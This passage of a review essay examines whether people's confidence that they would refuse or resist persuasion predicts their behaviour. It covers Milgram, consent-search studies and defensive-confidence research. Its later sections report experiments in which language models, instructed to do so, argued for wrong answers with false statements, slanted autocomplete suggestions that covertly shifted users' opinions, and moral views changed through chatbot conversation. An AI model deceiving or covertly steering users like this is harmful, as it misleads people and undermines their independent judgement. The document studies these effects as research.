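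One detail of the 2018 survey suggests that confidence plays some part. Everyone in the first three groups had believed the caller. Those stopped by bank or shop staff had been about as confident as those who lost money (93.1% and 95.2%), but those stopped by family members had been somewhat less confident (87.7%). Less confident people may be more likely to mention a strange call to a relative, whereas a bank clerk can step in whether or not the customer asks for advice. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have another cause, such as living with relatives who overhear the call. Researchers could check by asking people in all three groups whether they lived alone and who first brought up the call.

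## People who predict that they would refuse an order or a request

The fraud victims in the Japanese surveys described their earlier confidence from memory. Researchers who study obedience can avoid relying on memory because they create the situation themselves. They have often found very large gaps between how people predict they would respond and how people actually respond.

### Milgram's shock experiments

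Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man acted as a teacher and had to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an accomplice. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four prompts, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

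Milgram described the procedure in detail to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would continue to 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3, with an average of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did so, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

These students predicted what other people would do. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that he had also asked 39 psychiatrists, 31 college students and 40 middle-class adults when they themselves would stop. All 110 expected to defy the experimenter at some point. According to *The Perils of Obedience*, the psychiatrists also predicted that most other people would not go beyond 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be freed, that only 4% would reach 300 volts, and that about one person in a thousand would reach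 450 volts. In the version with spoken protests, 25 of 40 men (62.5%) reached 450 volts. According to the Open University, participants stopped at 368 volts on average, while members of the public had predicted about 140 volts.

Such errors have persisted even when researchers presented the experiment more vividly. In 1979 Bierbrauer showed students a re-enactment in which the teacher obeyed to the end, and they greatly underestimated how many people would obey. More recently, Mazzocco and colleagues had 414 adults read a gripping first-person account of the experiment, according to Neuroscience News. The readers predicted much less obedience than Milgram had found, and less for themselves than for the average person.

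Knowing the results of obedience experiments does not seem to make people more modest about themselves. In two studies with 1,617 participants, people imagined a task similar to Milgram's, in which following instructions would kill an animal. Those who already knew about obedience experiments expected more obedience from other people than those who did not, but not from themselves. In one study, they expected to stop earlier than the others expected to. They may have been right, since they would recognise a task so much like Milgram's. Their knowledge would help them less in a situation that did not remind them of a famous experiment.

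### Disputes over Milgram's data

Researchers who studied Milgram's archive found that his procedure was less uniform than he claimed, because the experimenter sometimes departed from the script. They also found that Milgram left some data unreported. The famous obedience rate of about 65% comes from only a few of his 23 versions of the experiment, and the rate varied widely between them. For instance, fewer people obeyed when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone.

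The most important dispute about the prediction gap is whether the teachers believed the shocks were real. They heard a man in apparent agony while a calm scientist assured them that he was in no danger, and some concluded that the experiment was staged. Milgram wrote in 1963 that nearly all of the teachers were convinced, and they rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But an analysis that he never published suggested that teachers who fully believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. If many of the obedient teachers didn't believe the shocks were real, they did not do what the 110 people predicted they themselves would refuse to do, and the true gap is smaller than it appears.

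Burger published a partial replication in 2009. To protect participants, he ended the experiment once they had decided whether to continue past 150 volts. He chose that point because 79% of the people who passed it in Milgram's version had gone on to the end. Burger found that 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. We don't know how many would have reached 450 volts. Burger also excluded volunteers who might have found the experience too distressing, and they could have behaved differently. But psychiatrists had expected most people to stop at 150 volts, so the replication supports at least that part of the gap between predicted and actual obedience. It also makes it unlikely that Milgram's results were peculiar to the early 1960s. Later researchers cite Blass (1999), a review of 35 years of obedience research,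 among other sources, as evidence that obedience rates are stable across time and place.

### A request to recruit one's friends

Milgram's experimenter prompted participants repeatedly and had them raise the shocks in small steps. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange used neither technique in *To defy or not to defy* (2012). At VU University in Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter asked 149 students, one at a time, for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would have meant losing the data.

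The experimenter said he wanted to repeat this experiment in Amsterdam. He asked each participant to write an enthusiastic statement about it, which he would email to the students they had named. The statement had to use at least two words from a short list that included "exciting" and "superb", and could not mention the harmful effects. He left participants alone for three minutes to think, then for seven more in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research ethics committee.

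The researchers gave a detailed description of this situation to 138 other students at the university and asked them, "What would you do?" Only 3.6% said they would obey, while 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report the experimenter. Of the 149 students who faced the request, 76.5% wrote the statement and did not report him, 14.1% refused to write it, and 9.4% reported him. Nine of the 14 who reported him had also written the statement, so 123 of the 149 (83%) did what he had asked.

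The 138 students also predicted what the average student at their university would do, and 18.8% thought that this student would obey. They underestimated obedience by 58 percentage points when predicting for others and by 73 when predicting for themselves. Thinking themselves better than their fellow students accounts for only 15 of those 73 points, and most of the error came from misjudging how the situation would affect students in general.

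The description that the predictors read may account for some of the gap. They had to know about the forms to say they would use them, whereas the participants had to notice the forms and work out what they were for. That could help explain why so few participants reported the experimenter, but not why so few refused to write the statement. Participants may have written it because they trusted the committee to stop a dangerous experiment, and a student reading about the situation might have given that safeguard less weight.

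Participants also completed a personality questionnaire. None of its six dimensions distinguished those who obeyed from those who refused or reported the experimenter. Bocchiaro and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed differences, since only 35 people defied the experimenter.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

The Amsterdam students put others at risk, whereas Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, chose a request that was against the interests of the people who granted it. They were interested in police searches because American police can search someone without a warrant if that person consents, and judges then have to decide whether the person felt free to refuse.

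In their first study, they randomly assigned 203 students at an American university to two groups. An undergraduate experimenter in everyday clothes asked each member of one group, "can you please unlock your phone and hand it to me?" The experimenter added only that they needed to take it out of the room for a moment to check for some things. Members of the other group sat in the same laboratory, imagined the same experimenter making the same request, and answered the question "Would you hand over your phone in this scenario?"

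Of those who imagined the request, 27.6% said they would hand over their phone. Of the 103 who received it, 100 did, 56 of them without hesitating. Only two expressed unease or objected, although half of all participants kept sensitive information such as passwords on their phones. Those who received the request also felt less free to refuse (3.28 on a seven-point scale) than the others expected to feel (4.14).

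The second study, with another 200 students, tested whether people comply because they do not know they can refuse. The experimenter told half of them that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of those who heard this notice, 81% were sure they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who did not. Compliance was 83.0% with the notice and 90.4% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only about 50 people facing the request in each condition, the notice might have reduced compliance by as much as 20 percentage points without the researchers being able to confirm it.

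Among those who only imagined the request, predicted compliance instead rose from 12.2% without the notice to 30.4% with it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps the notice made the request seem more respectable. The two groups agreed about the consequences of refusing, so a misunderstanding of the rules cannot explain the large gap between predicted and actual compliance.

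Sommers and Bohns also compared people's expectations with police records. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. The researchers asked 99 people online to guess the percentage who agreed, offering a dollar for a nearly exact answer, and the average guess was 65%. Half of the guesses were 80% or higher, so the error looks smaller when compared with other American records, in which 85–90% of drivers agree. The participants were guessing about other drivers, so their answers do not show how they thought they would respond themselves. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) extended the work to other types of search, different consequences and a different demographic sample, and participants still underestimated compliance.

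### The most that a prediction of refusal can be worth

The percentages from these studies limit how informative a prediction of refusal can be. In the first phone study, 72.4% of the predictors said they would refuse, but only 2.9% of the other group did. Suppose, as generously as possible, that everyone who would refuse also says so. Then at most 2.9 ÷ 72.4, or 4%, of the predictions of refusal can be right. The same assumption gives the highest possible likelihood ratio, because the remaining 69.5% of people must predict refusal and then comply:

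1 ÷ (69.5 ÷ 97.1) ≈ 1.40

The table gives these limits for each study. For the Amsterdam experiment, it counts people who reported the experimenter as having refused.

| Situation | Predicted refusal | Actual refusal | Highest share of predictions that can be right | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's shocks, with spoken protests | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.00 |
| Statement to recruit fellow students | 96.4% | 23.5% | 24% | 1.05 |
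| Phone, first study | 72.4% | 2.9% | 4% | 1.40 |
| Phone, second study, without notice | 87.8% | 9.6% | 11% | 1.16 |
| Phone, second study, with notice | 69.6% | 17.0% | 24% | 1.58 |

The limits are rough because they treat percentages from small groups as exact. Only three people refused in the first phone study, for example. The limits are also best cases, and the true ratios could be 1 or lower.

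Comparing people's predictions for themselves with their predictions for others would not have reliably revealed these errors. In the first phone study, the predictors thought they were more likely to hand over their phone than a reasonable person would be (27.6% against 14.1%), yet they still badly overestimated how likely they were to refuse. In the second, they thought they were less likely than a reasonable person to hand it over. A reasonable person is not quite the same as an average one, so this is only a rough test of whether people thought they were more resistant than others.

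### Why refusing is harder than people expect

Refusing a request to someone's face suggests that the request is improper or the person untrustworthy. Most people find this embarrassing and will put up with a lot to avoid it. Some psychologists think this embarrassment, more than respect for authority, kept participants in Milgram's experiments pressing the shock switches, since stopping meant telling the experimenter that he was doing something immoral. Bohns and her colleagues have had participants approach more than 14,000 strangers with requests such as lending a phone or defacing a library book. People found it harder to refuse than others had expected, even though the people asking had little authority. They agreed less often when the request came by email or on a flyer, which suggests that the presence of another person matters.

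People easily overlook embarrassment when they predict their own behavior, because they do not feel it while reading a description of the situation. The American economist George Loewenstein used the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for the difficulty people in a calm, or "cold", state have in predicting how they will act in a "hot" state such as fear, anger or hunger. People in a hot state also make errors in predicting their reactions in a cold one. For example, hungry people expect to enjoy spaghetti for breakfast more than people who have just eaten do.

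Van Boven and colleagues tested this explanation in 2012 by asking students whether they would be willing to dance in front of an audience. Students asked well in advance of the performance overestimated their willingness. Those who had just watched a frightening film clip predicted it more accurately, as did students in another experiment who had watched an infuriating clip. Neither clip gave any information about dancing, which suggests that being calm contributed to the overestimates.

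This explanation fits Milgram's experiment very well. Many of the teachers sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. The explanation fits the phone studies less well, because most participants handed over their phones without visible distress. Some may have complied before thinking about it. Sommers and Bohns compare them with people waiting to use a photocopier in a 1970s experiment by Langer and colleagues. Those people let someone go ahead of them as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. If the phone participants complied out of habit, the predictors were wrong because being asked for a prediction made them think about whether to refuse.

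### Overconfident people and temptation

People who expect to keep control of themselves may also take risks that others avoid. In *The restraint bias*, Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) reported four studies of impulses such as hunger and cigarette cravings, and found that people overestimate their ability to control them. According to a summary from the Kellogg School of Management, where Nordgren worked, the researchers expected calm people to overestimate their self-control and people feeling the impulse to judge it more realistically. In one study, participants chose a snack to take away and could earn a reward by bringing it back uneaten. Those who had just eaten chose a more tempting snack than hungry participants did, and were less likely to bring it back.

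Another of the studies changed people's confidence instead of only measuring it. The researchers gave 53 smokers a sham test and told them at random that they had high or low self-control. The smokers could then win money by watching the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. They chose whether to keep a cigarette in another room, on the desk, in their hand or unlit in their mouth, and earned more for the harder options, according to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*. Smokers in the high self-control group chose, on average, to hold the cigarette. They lit up three times as often as the low self-control group, according to Scientific American.

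Because the researchers assigned the test results at random, the difference in confidence must have caused the difference in behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the fraud surveys that confidence can be harmful. But the confident smokers may have failed more often only because they chose a harder test, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are worse at resisting a cigarette already in their hand.

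A study of people trying to stop smoking measured their confidence before the outcome was known, which the police surveys could not do. The researchers recruited 55 people from a programme for giving up smoking who had not smoked for at least three weeks. The Psychologist reports that those who claimed more control over their impulses were less inclined to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers. Four months later, people with an inflated sense of control were more likely to have started smoking again. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so confident people may have differed in other ways, such as having more friends who smoked.

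Agreeing to hear a salesman out because one is sure of saying no would be similar to holding the cigarette. The smoking studies make it plausible that confident people would do this more often, but those studies concerned an urge from a person's own body, not a salesman who can adapt his arguments to the listener.

### Legitimate requests and prior commitments

In all of these studies, one group made the predictions and a different group faced the requests. In the phone studies, random assignment makes it very unlikely that one group was naturally more compliant. The Amsterdam researchers used two samples from the same university, and Milgram compared psychiatrists and students with men who had answered an advertisement. In those two cases, differences between the groups could account for some of the gap.

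Requests from university researchers also have a legitimacy that a stranger's would not. Sommers and Bohns note that students may have handed over their phones because they knew the university would not allow an experiment to do them serious harm. If so, complying was sensible, even though other students had predicted that they would refuse. Sommers and Bohns think it more likely that people felt pressured into doing something they considered unreasonable. In the second study, 17 of the 91 students who had complied said that a reasonable person would not have done so. But most of those who faced the request thought a reasonable person would comply, either because the request had seemed harmless or because they wanted to justify what they had just done.

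People also overestimate their resistance when nobody has a researcher's authority. In an experiment by Woodzicka and LaFrance, 68% of respondents thought that they would refuse to answer at least one sexually harassing question in a job interview, but nobody refused when an interviewer asked such questions. Although an interviewer has power over an applicant, Crosby and Wilson also found a gap when the other person had no claim to obedience. Half of their respondents expected to confront someone who made a homophobic insult, but nobody who heard one did.

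People do refuse some orders. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person who was failing a test. Only 30% followed the orders to the end. If 70% of people refuse, someone who predicts that they would refuse will often be right.

None of the participants in these experiments had resolved to refuse before they arrived. They did not know what the experimenter would ask, and most had little time to think about it. Someone who knows which request is coming and has promised to refuse it is in a better position to do so, and some experiments suggest that such a commitment can change behaviour a great deal.

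In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), Sherman asked people to predict how they would respond to a request that someone later made. Fewer people predicted that they would agree to write an essay against their own opinions than actually agreed in a group that had made no prediction. But those who had predicted that they would refuse tended to do so when asked. Predicting also made people more helpful. About 31% of those who had first predicted whether they would collect money for a cancer charity later agreed to do so, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction.

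In Sherman's experiments, predicting their own behavior made people more likely to act as they had predicted, which removed much of the gap between prediction and behavior. The results of the phone studies may therefore not fully apply to people who have publicly said they would refuse, since they may refuse partly because they said so, as in the strategy of self-assertion. The effect also complicates measuring the likelihood ratio by asking people for a prediction and then testing them, because the question itself may make them more resistant.

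An explicit promise can have an even larger effect. In an experiment that Moriarty published in 1975, a researcher left a radio on a beach blanket and walked away. An accomplice then stole it. Only 4 of 20 people nearby tried to stop the thief. When the researcher had first asked people to watch his things and they had agreed, 19 of 20 overcame the awkwardness of confronting a stranger and tried to stop the theft.

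Both experiments are encouraging for anyone who has made a commitment, including a keeper who has resolved to say no. But Sherman's participants only had to answer a single request, and the bystanders on the beach did not face two hours of persuasion from the thief.

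## People who are confident they can defend their views

Nobody can promise to stay unconvinced by an argument they have not heard. They can only say how well they expect to defend their views. In *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) studied defensive confidence, the belief that one can successfully defend one's views against opposing arguments.

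To measure it, they interviewed political and religious activists, students and other people in Florida about what it was like to have their attitudes attacked. From these interviews they wrote a questionnaire of 12 statements, such as "I could stand by my ideas in front of anybody", which people rate from 1 (not at all characteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic of me). In a sample of 225 students, the average answer was about 3.7.

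The scores were stable over time. When 48 students answered the questionnaire again two weeks later, the correlation between their scores was .83. Scores were less consistent across topics. Another 146 students answered versions about six specific issues, including abortion, gun control and the prominence of their university's football team, and the correlations between issues ranged from .26 to .53. Albarracín and Mitchell concluded that defensive confidence is a general trait, but these correlations are low enough that someone could be confident about defending their views on football and much less confident about gun control.

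Confident students also tended to have opinions about many things (a correlation of .46) and, in a second sample, to be confident public speakers (.47). Their confidence correlated only .14 with verbal intelligence. The questionnaire may therefore measure how comfortable people feel in an argument more than how well they argue.

### Choosing to hear the other side

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) found in the meta-analysis *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* that most people somewhat prefer information that agrees with them. This preference protects their attitudes by keeping them away from arguments that might change their minds. Albarracín and Mitchell suspected that people who doubt they can defend their views rely on this protection, while confident people think they don't need it.

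In experiments on defensive confidence, participants chose between articles that supported and articles that opposed their own views on abortion or euthanasia. People with high defensive confidence had a weaker preference for articles they agreed with. According to Albarracín and Karan, the same happened when the researchers induced confidence experimentally, which suggests that confidence itself affects the choice. In the last study, participants read the material they had asked for, and the confident ones were more likely to change their attitudes. For example, people who supported abortion rights endorsed abortion less after reading messages against it.

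This can happen even if confident people are right about their ability. Suppose an opposing article persuades 30% of confident readers and 40% of doubtful ones. If 80 out of 100 confident people choose to read it, 24 of them change their minds. If only 40 out of 100 doubtful people read it, 16 do. The confident people argue better but change more often. Among these 200 people, the likelihood ratio for a claim of confidence is

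(76 ÷ 160) ÷ (24 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.79

so the claim is slight evidence that a person will yield. If everyone had to read the article, 30 confident and 40 doubtful people would change their minds, and the ratio would be

(70 ÷ 130) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.26

The same claim from the same people would then be slight evidence of resistance. These numbers are invented, but they show why a listener needs to know whether the speaker can avoid the message.

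Albarracín and Mitchell limited their prediction to strong arguments. Weak arguments can make people harder to persuade, as in McGuire and Papageorgis's inoculation experiment, and this may happen to confident people who read mostly weak objections. Albarracín and Mitchell's experiments also do not show that confidence makes people gullible, because some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds.

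One of the experiments on choosing articles had only 40 participants, but later research on confidence offers some support. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias* describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Germans looked for information about treatments for mental illness. Participants with low confidence in their attitudes tended to choose blog posts that agreed with them. Their attitudes also became more extreme when the sources were credible. The researchers think that low confidence made opposing information feel more threatening.

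### Being sure of a view

The German experiment concerned attitude certainty, which is how sure people are that their view is correct, not how sure they are that nobody could change it. A woman may be certain that the death penalty is wrong and still expect to lose a debate about it with a good lawyer. The lawyer may have no firm opinion on the issue but trust himself to defend whatever opinion he has.

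People who are certain of an attitude are generally more resistant to persuasion. Albarracín and Karan list certainty among the features of lasting attitudes, along with having few mixed feelings and knowing a lot about the subject. In experiments that Tormala and Petty published in 2002, people who had resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original attitude, but only if they believed the message was strong. The added certainty made them more resistant to a later attack. In 2006, Tormala, Clarkson and Petty found that people who thought they had resisted badly could become less certain and more vulnerable to the next message, even though their attitudes had not changed.

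People in these experiments based their certainty partly on how well they thought they had done, so someone who mistakes a weak argument for a strong one can become surer than they should be. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker reported in 2008 that making people more certain increased their resistance if their feelings about the topic were all positive or all negative, but reduced it if their feelings were mixed. People who are certain that a question has two sides seem to be open to arguments for both.

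The two kinds of confidence can also have different effects on whether people look for information. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes a study where French participants judged whether news headlines on contentious topics were true. They could pay a small fee to find out or to avoid finding out, and were keener to find out when they were less confident in their judgement. People who are unsure whether a headline is true have a reason to look for information, but those who doubt they can defend a cherished opinion have a reason to avoid it. The results for certainty are mixed, however. Unlike the German researchers, Fransen and colleagues cite studies in which people with more extreme opinions were more likely to choose articles that agreed with them.

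Confidence that one can't be persuaded is a belief about oneself, and such beliefs can be hard to correct. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, participants formed beliefs about their own abilities from feedback on a task. When later feedback contradicted these beliefs, they adjusted them much less than they had at the beginning, especially if they had become confident. This may have been reasonable, since the earlier feedback was evidence too. But someone who has resisted many clumsy sales pitches could similarly learn too little from the first skillful one that persuades them.

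### A scale that does not ask about resistance

Researchers can also try to predict who will yield without asking people how resistant they are. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents StP-II, the second version of a susceptibility-to-persuasion scale, developed mainly to study why people comply with scams. The scale has 54 items in ten groups, which cover traits such as self-control, thinking ahead, wanting to appear consistent, and following other people's choices. For instance, respondents say whether they would bet a day's income on a horse race and whether they think advertising is essential.

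The researchers took the items from existing questionnaires and tested them on 779 people recruited online, mostly from India and the United States. People's answers were highly consistent across the items (a reliability of about .95 out of 1). This shows that the items measure something in common, but not that their scores predict what people do.

Modic and colleagues divided falling for a scam into three stages to see whether the scale is relevant to fraud: finding the offer plausible, responding to it, and losing something to the fraudster. They expected susceptible people to be more likely to go through all three. In a second study, they compared people's scores with their own accounts of complying with scams, and concluded that the scale is valid. Earlier work by Modic and Lea had linked scam compliance to social influence and poor self-control.

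This evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the Japanese police surveys. People who never noticed they had been cheated cannot report it, and victims may describe themselves as impulsive because they fell for a scam. A stronger test would be to try to persuade people directly and compare the results with their scores.

### Advice from assistants that were always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in three of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

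Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew that the advisor might be wrong, but not that it had instructions to persuade them.

In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

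| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, participants had been close to guessing on the fifth question, so many would have switched without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues put the share expected by chance at about 40%. Experiment 3 was a much harder test for the assistant, which had to talk 203 students out of the correct answer they had been surest of. Without feedback, it succeeded in more than four in ten cases, and its record of being right or wrong made no significant difference. Among other students who received no feedback and saw only a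 message asserting the wrong answer, fewer than one in five adopted it, so conversation made the assistant considerably more persuasive.

With feedback, people learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, though not always enough. In Experiment 1, they said they would be unlikely to follow such an assistant's advice in a real situation (2.5 out of 7), although 61% had just adopted its answer. Timing may explain part of the difference, because they gave the rating after learning whether the last answer was correct.

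Experiment 4 also used human advisors, who had the same task. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was an AI system and 65% of the time when it was a person.

Participants had little reason to resist persuasion. They earned nothing for correct answers and probably cared less about billiard balls than about their politics or their savings. It is also often sensible to defer to someone who seems to know more physics. But when the assistant argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. Much of this persuasion was therefore manipulation.

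### Who held out against the assistants

In all four experiments, participants who were more confident in their original answer were harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues pooled data from the conversations with AI systems in which the assistant's earlier record could not distort the comparison. Among participants whose original answer was correct, they estimated that the assistant would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among those whose original answer was wrong, the estimates were 83% and 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

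Confidence therefore seems to have protected people mainly when they were right, perhaps because they knew some of the reasons for their answer. But it was a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The susceptibility scale predicted persuasion less well. Participants in the first three experiments completed its 30-item version, and within each experiment their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. A relationship became clear only when the researchers combined the experiments. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being persuaded. Participants completed the scale after the conversations, so being persuaded could have affected their answers.

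Most of this relationship came from need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought. Participants who scored a standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to adopt the assistant's answer. When the researchers applied a stricter standard because they had tested ten traits, the link with changes in confidence remained significant, but the link with adopting the answer narrowly missed significance. The finding is plausible because participants had to work through fluent, detailed arguments to find the mistakes. It may not extend to arguments without obvious mistakes, since the earlier studies that Albarracín and Karan cite found that people who enjoy thinking resist weak messages.

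People can be very confident that they can defend their views without much liking the work of checking an argument. In Albarracín and Mitchell's samples, defensive confidence correlated at about .25 with need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. The two traits were therefore largely separate, sharing only about 6% of their variation.

Knowledge of the subject gave no reliable protection. Participants with more training in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and confident on questions in those fields, but no more resistant to the assistant. In probability, those with more training were slightly easier to persuade. However, participants rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study can't show how a professional physicist would have done. As with doctors and forensic examiners, researchers would have to test the professionals directly.

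People may accept a wrong answer even when they have just worked towards the right one. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a talking robot. After all of them had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one. Three agreed at once, 11 agreed after a debate and eight did not agree. The researchers suggest that students who consider themselves good at mathematics may resist more, but they offer this as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

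### How far a self-report can shift the odds

The estimates from Jones and colleagues allow a rough calculation of what people's answers about themselves are worth. Take two equally large groups who have the right answer, one 90% confident and the other 50% confident. The assistant fails to persuade 40% of the confident group and 18% of the other. The likelihood ratio for being confident is

(40 ÷ 58) ÷ (60 ÷ 142) ≈ 1.6

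For people with the wrong answer, the same calculation gives about 1.2. A listener who does not know which answer is right should expect a value in between.

A score on the susceptibility scale predicts persuasion about as well as a person's confidence in a wrong answer does. If the assistant persuades 70% of people on average, it would persuade about 66% of those who score one standard deviation below the mean and 74% of those who score one above. Learning that someone has the lower score would raise the estimated chance that they resist from 30% to 34%. Scores could help a bank decide which of its million customers to warn first, but they are of very little use for predicting whether any one customer will resist.

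Jones and colleagues did not ask participants whether they expected to resist, so neither figure is the likelihood ratio for the claim "nobody could change my mind". Albarracín and Mitchell asked a similar question and found that more confident people changed their views more. Their result applies to people who can choose what to read, and could differ for people who have to hear the argument.

Self-reports are therefore likely to be more useful when they cover a particular view and the reasons for it than when they cover a general ability to resist persuasion. Asking people what they would do if challenged also helps, since those who would walk away are not relying on their skill in argument. A keeper who is free to end a conversation with an AI system can avoid much of the risk by doing so, but a very confident keeper may see the least need to.

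## People whose views were moved by AI systems

Email programs and word processors now routinely offer AI suggestions for completing a sentence, and these suggestions can favour one side of an issue. The writer may see only a phrase that fits the sentence, whereas the students who discussed physics with a misleading assistant could see when it disagreed with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether slanted suggestions change what people think as well as what they write.

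### Suggestions that finish a sentence

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total, for which researchers built a simple word processor. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, and could accept them by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, a language model that the researchers had set up to favour standardised tests. A third group wrote without the tool but first read a list of the model's arguments. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

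People who used the slanted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The tool also had a stronger effect than the list, so reading new arguments cannot fully explain the result. About 30% of the tool's users accepted none of its suggestions, and they were also closer to its position. This finding is less certain than the main comparison because people who reject every suggestion may hold different opinions from other writers.

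In the second experiment, 1,097 people reported their attitudes weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. A newer model, GPT-4, gave suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The writers' attitudes again moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's did not move.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

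The suggestions were one-sided by design, so the people who called them balanced were mistaken. It is harder to tell how many were mistaken about whether the suggestions had influenced their own thinking. A minority may account for most of the change, as with the doctors' prescriptions. If a quarter of the writers had moved by two points and the rest had not moved, the average shift would also be half a point, and most of the denials could be true. The second experiment recorded attitudes beforehand, so researchers could compare each writer's denial with the change in that writer's attitude, although some people's answers will have drifted over several weeks for other reasons.

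Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations of how writing could change an attitude. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, they may infer their opinion from their own essay, or the arguments they have just written may come to mind more easily. In all three cases, people are influenced by what they wrote themselves, so a writer who later wonders whether the tool swayed her will remember composing an argument, which feels like thinking for herself.

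### Changed answers that people accepted as their own

Swedish psychologists had already found that people often fail to notice when someone changes their stated choices, a failure the psychologists called choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

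Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They designed a paper survey so that two of each person's answers later appeared reversed. When people reviewed their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. Nobody had given them a reason to change their minds, so the experiment does not measure persuasion, but it adds to the evidence that people misremember their earlier opinions.

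Chatbots can change people's moral judgements by discussing them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. For four other scenarios, they talked with a neutral chatbot about non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards and about two weeks later.

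| Conversation | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. For leniency, the ratings do not support this. The 47 people also became slightly more lenient about the scenarios they had not discussed in moral terms. After subtracting that drift, the effect was the same both times:

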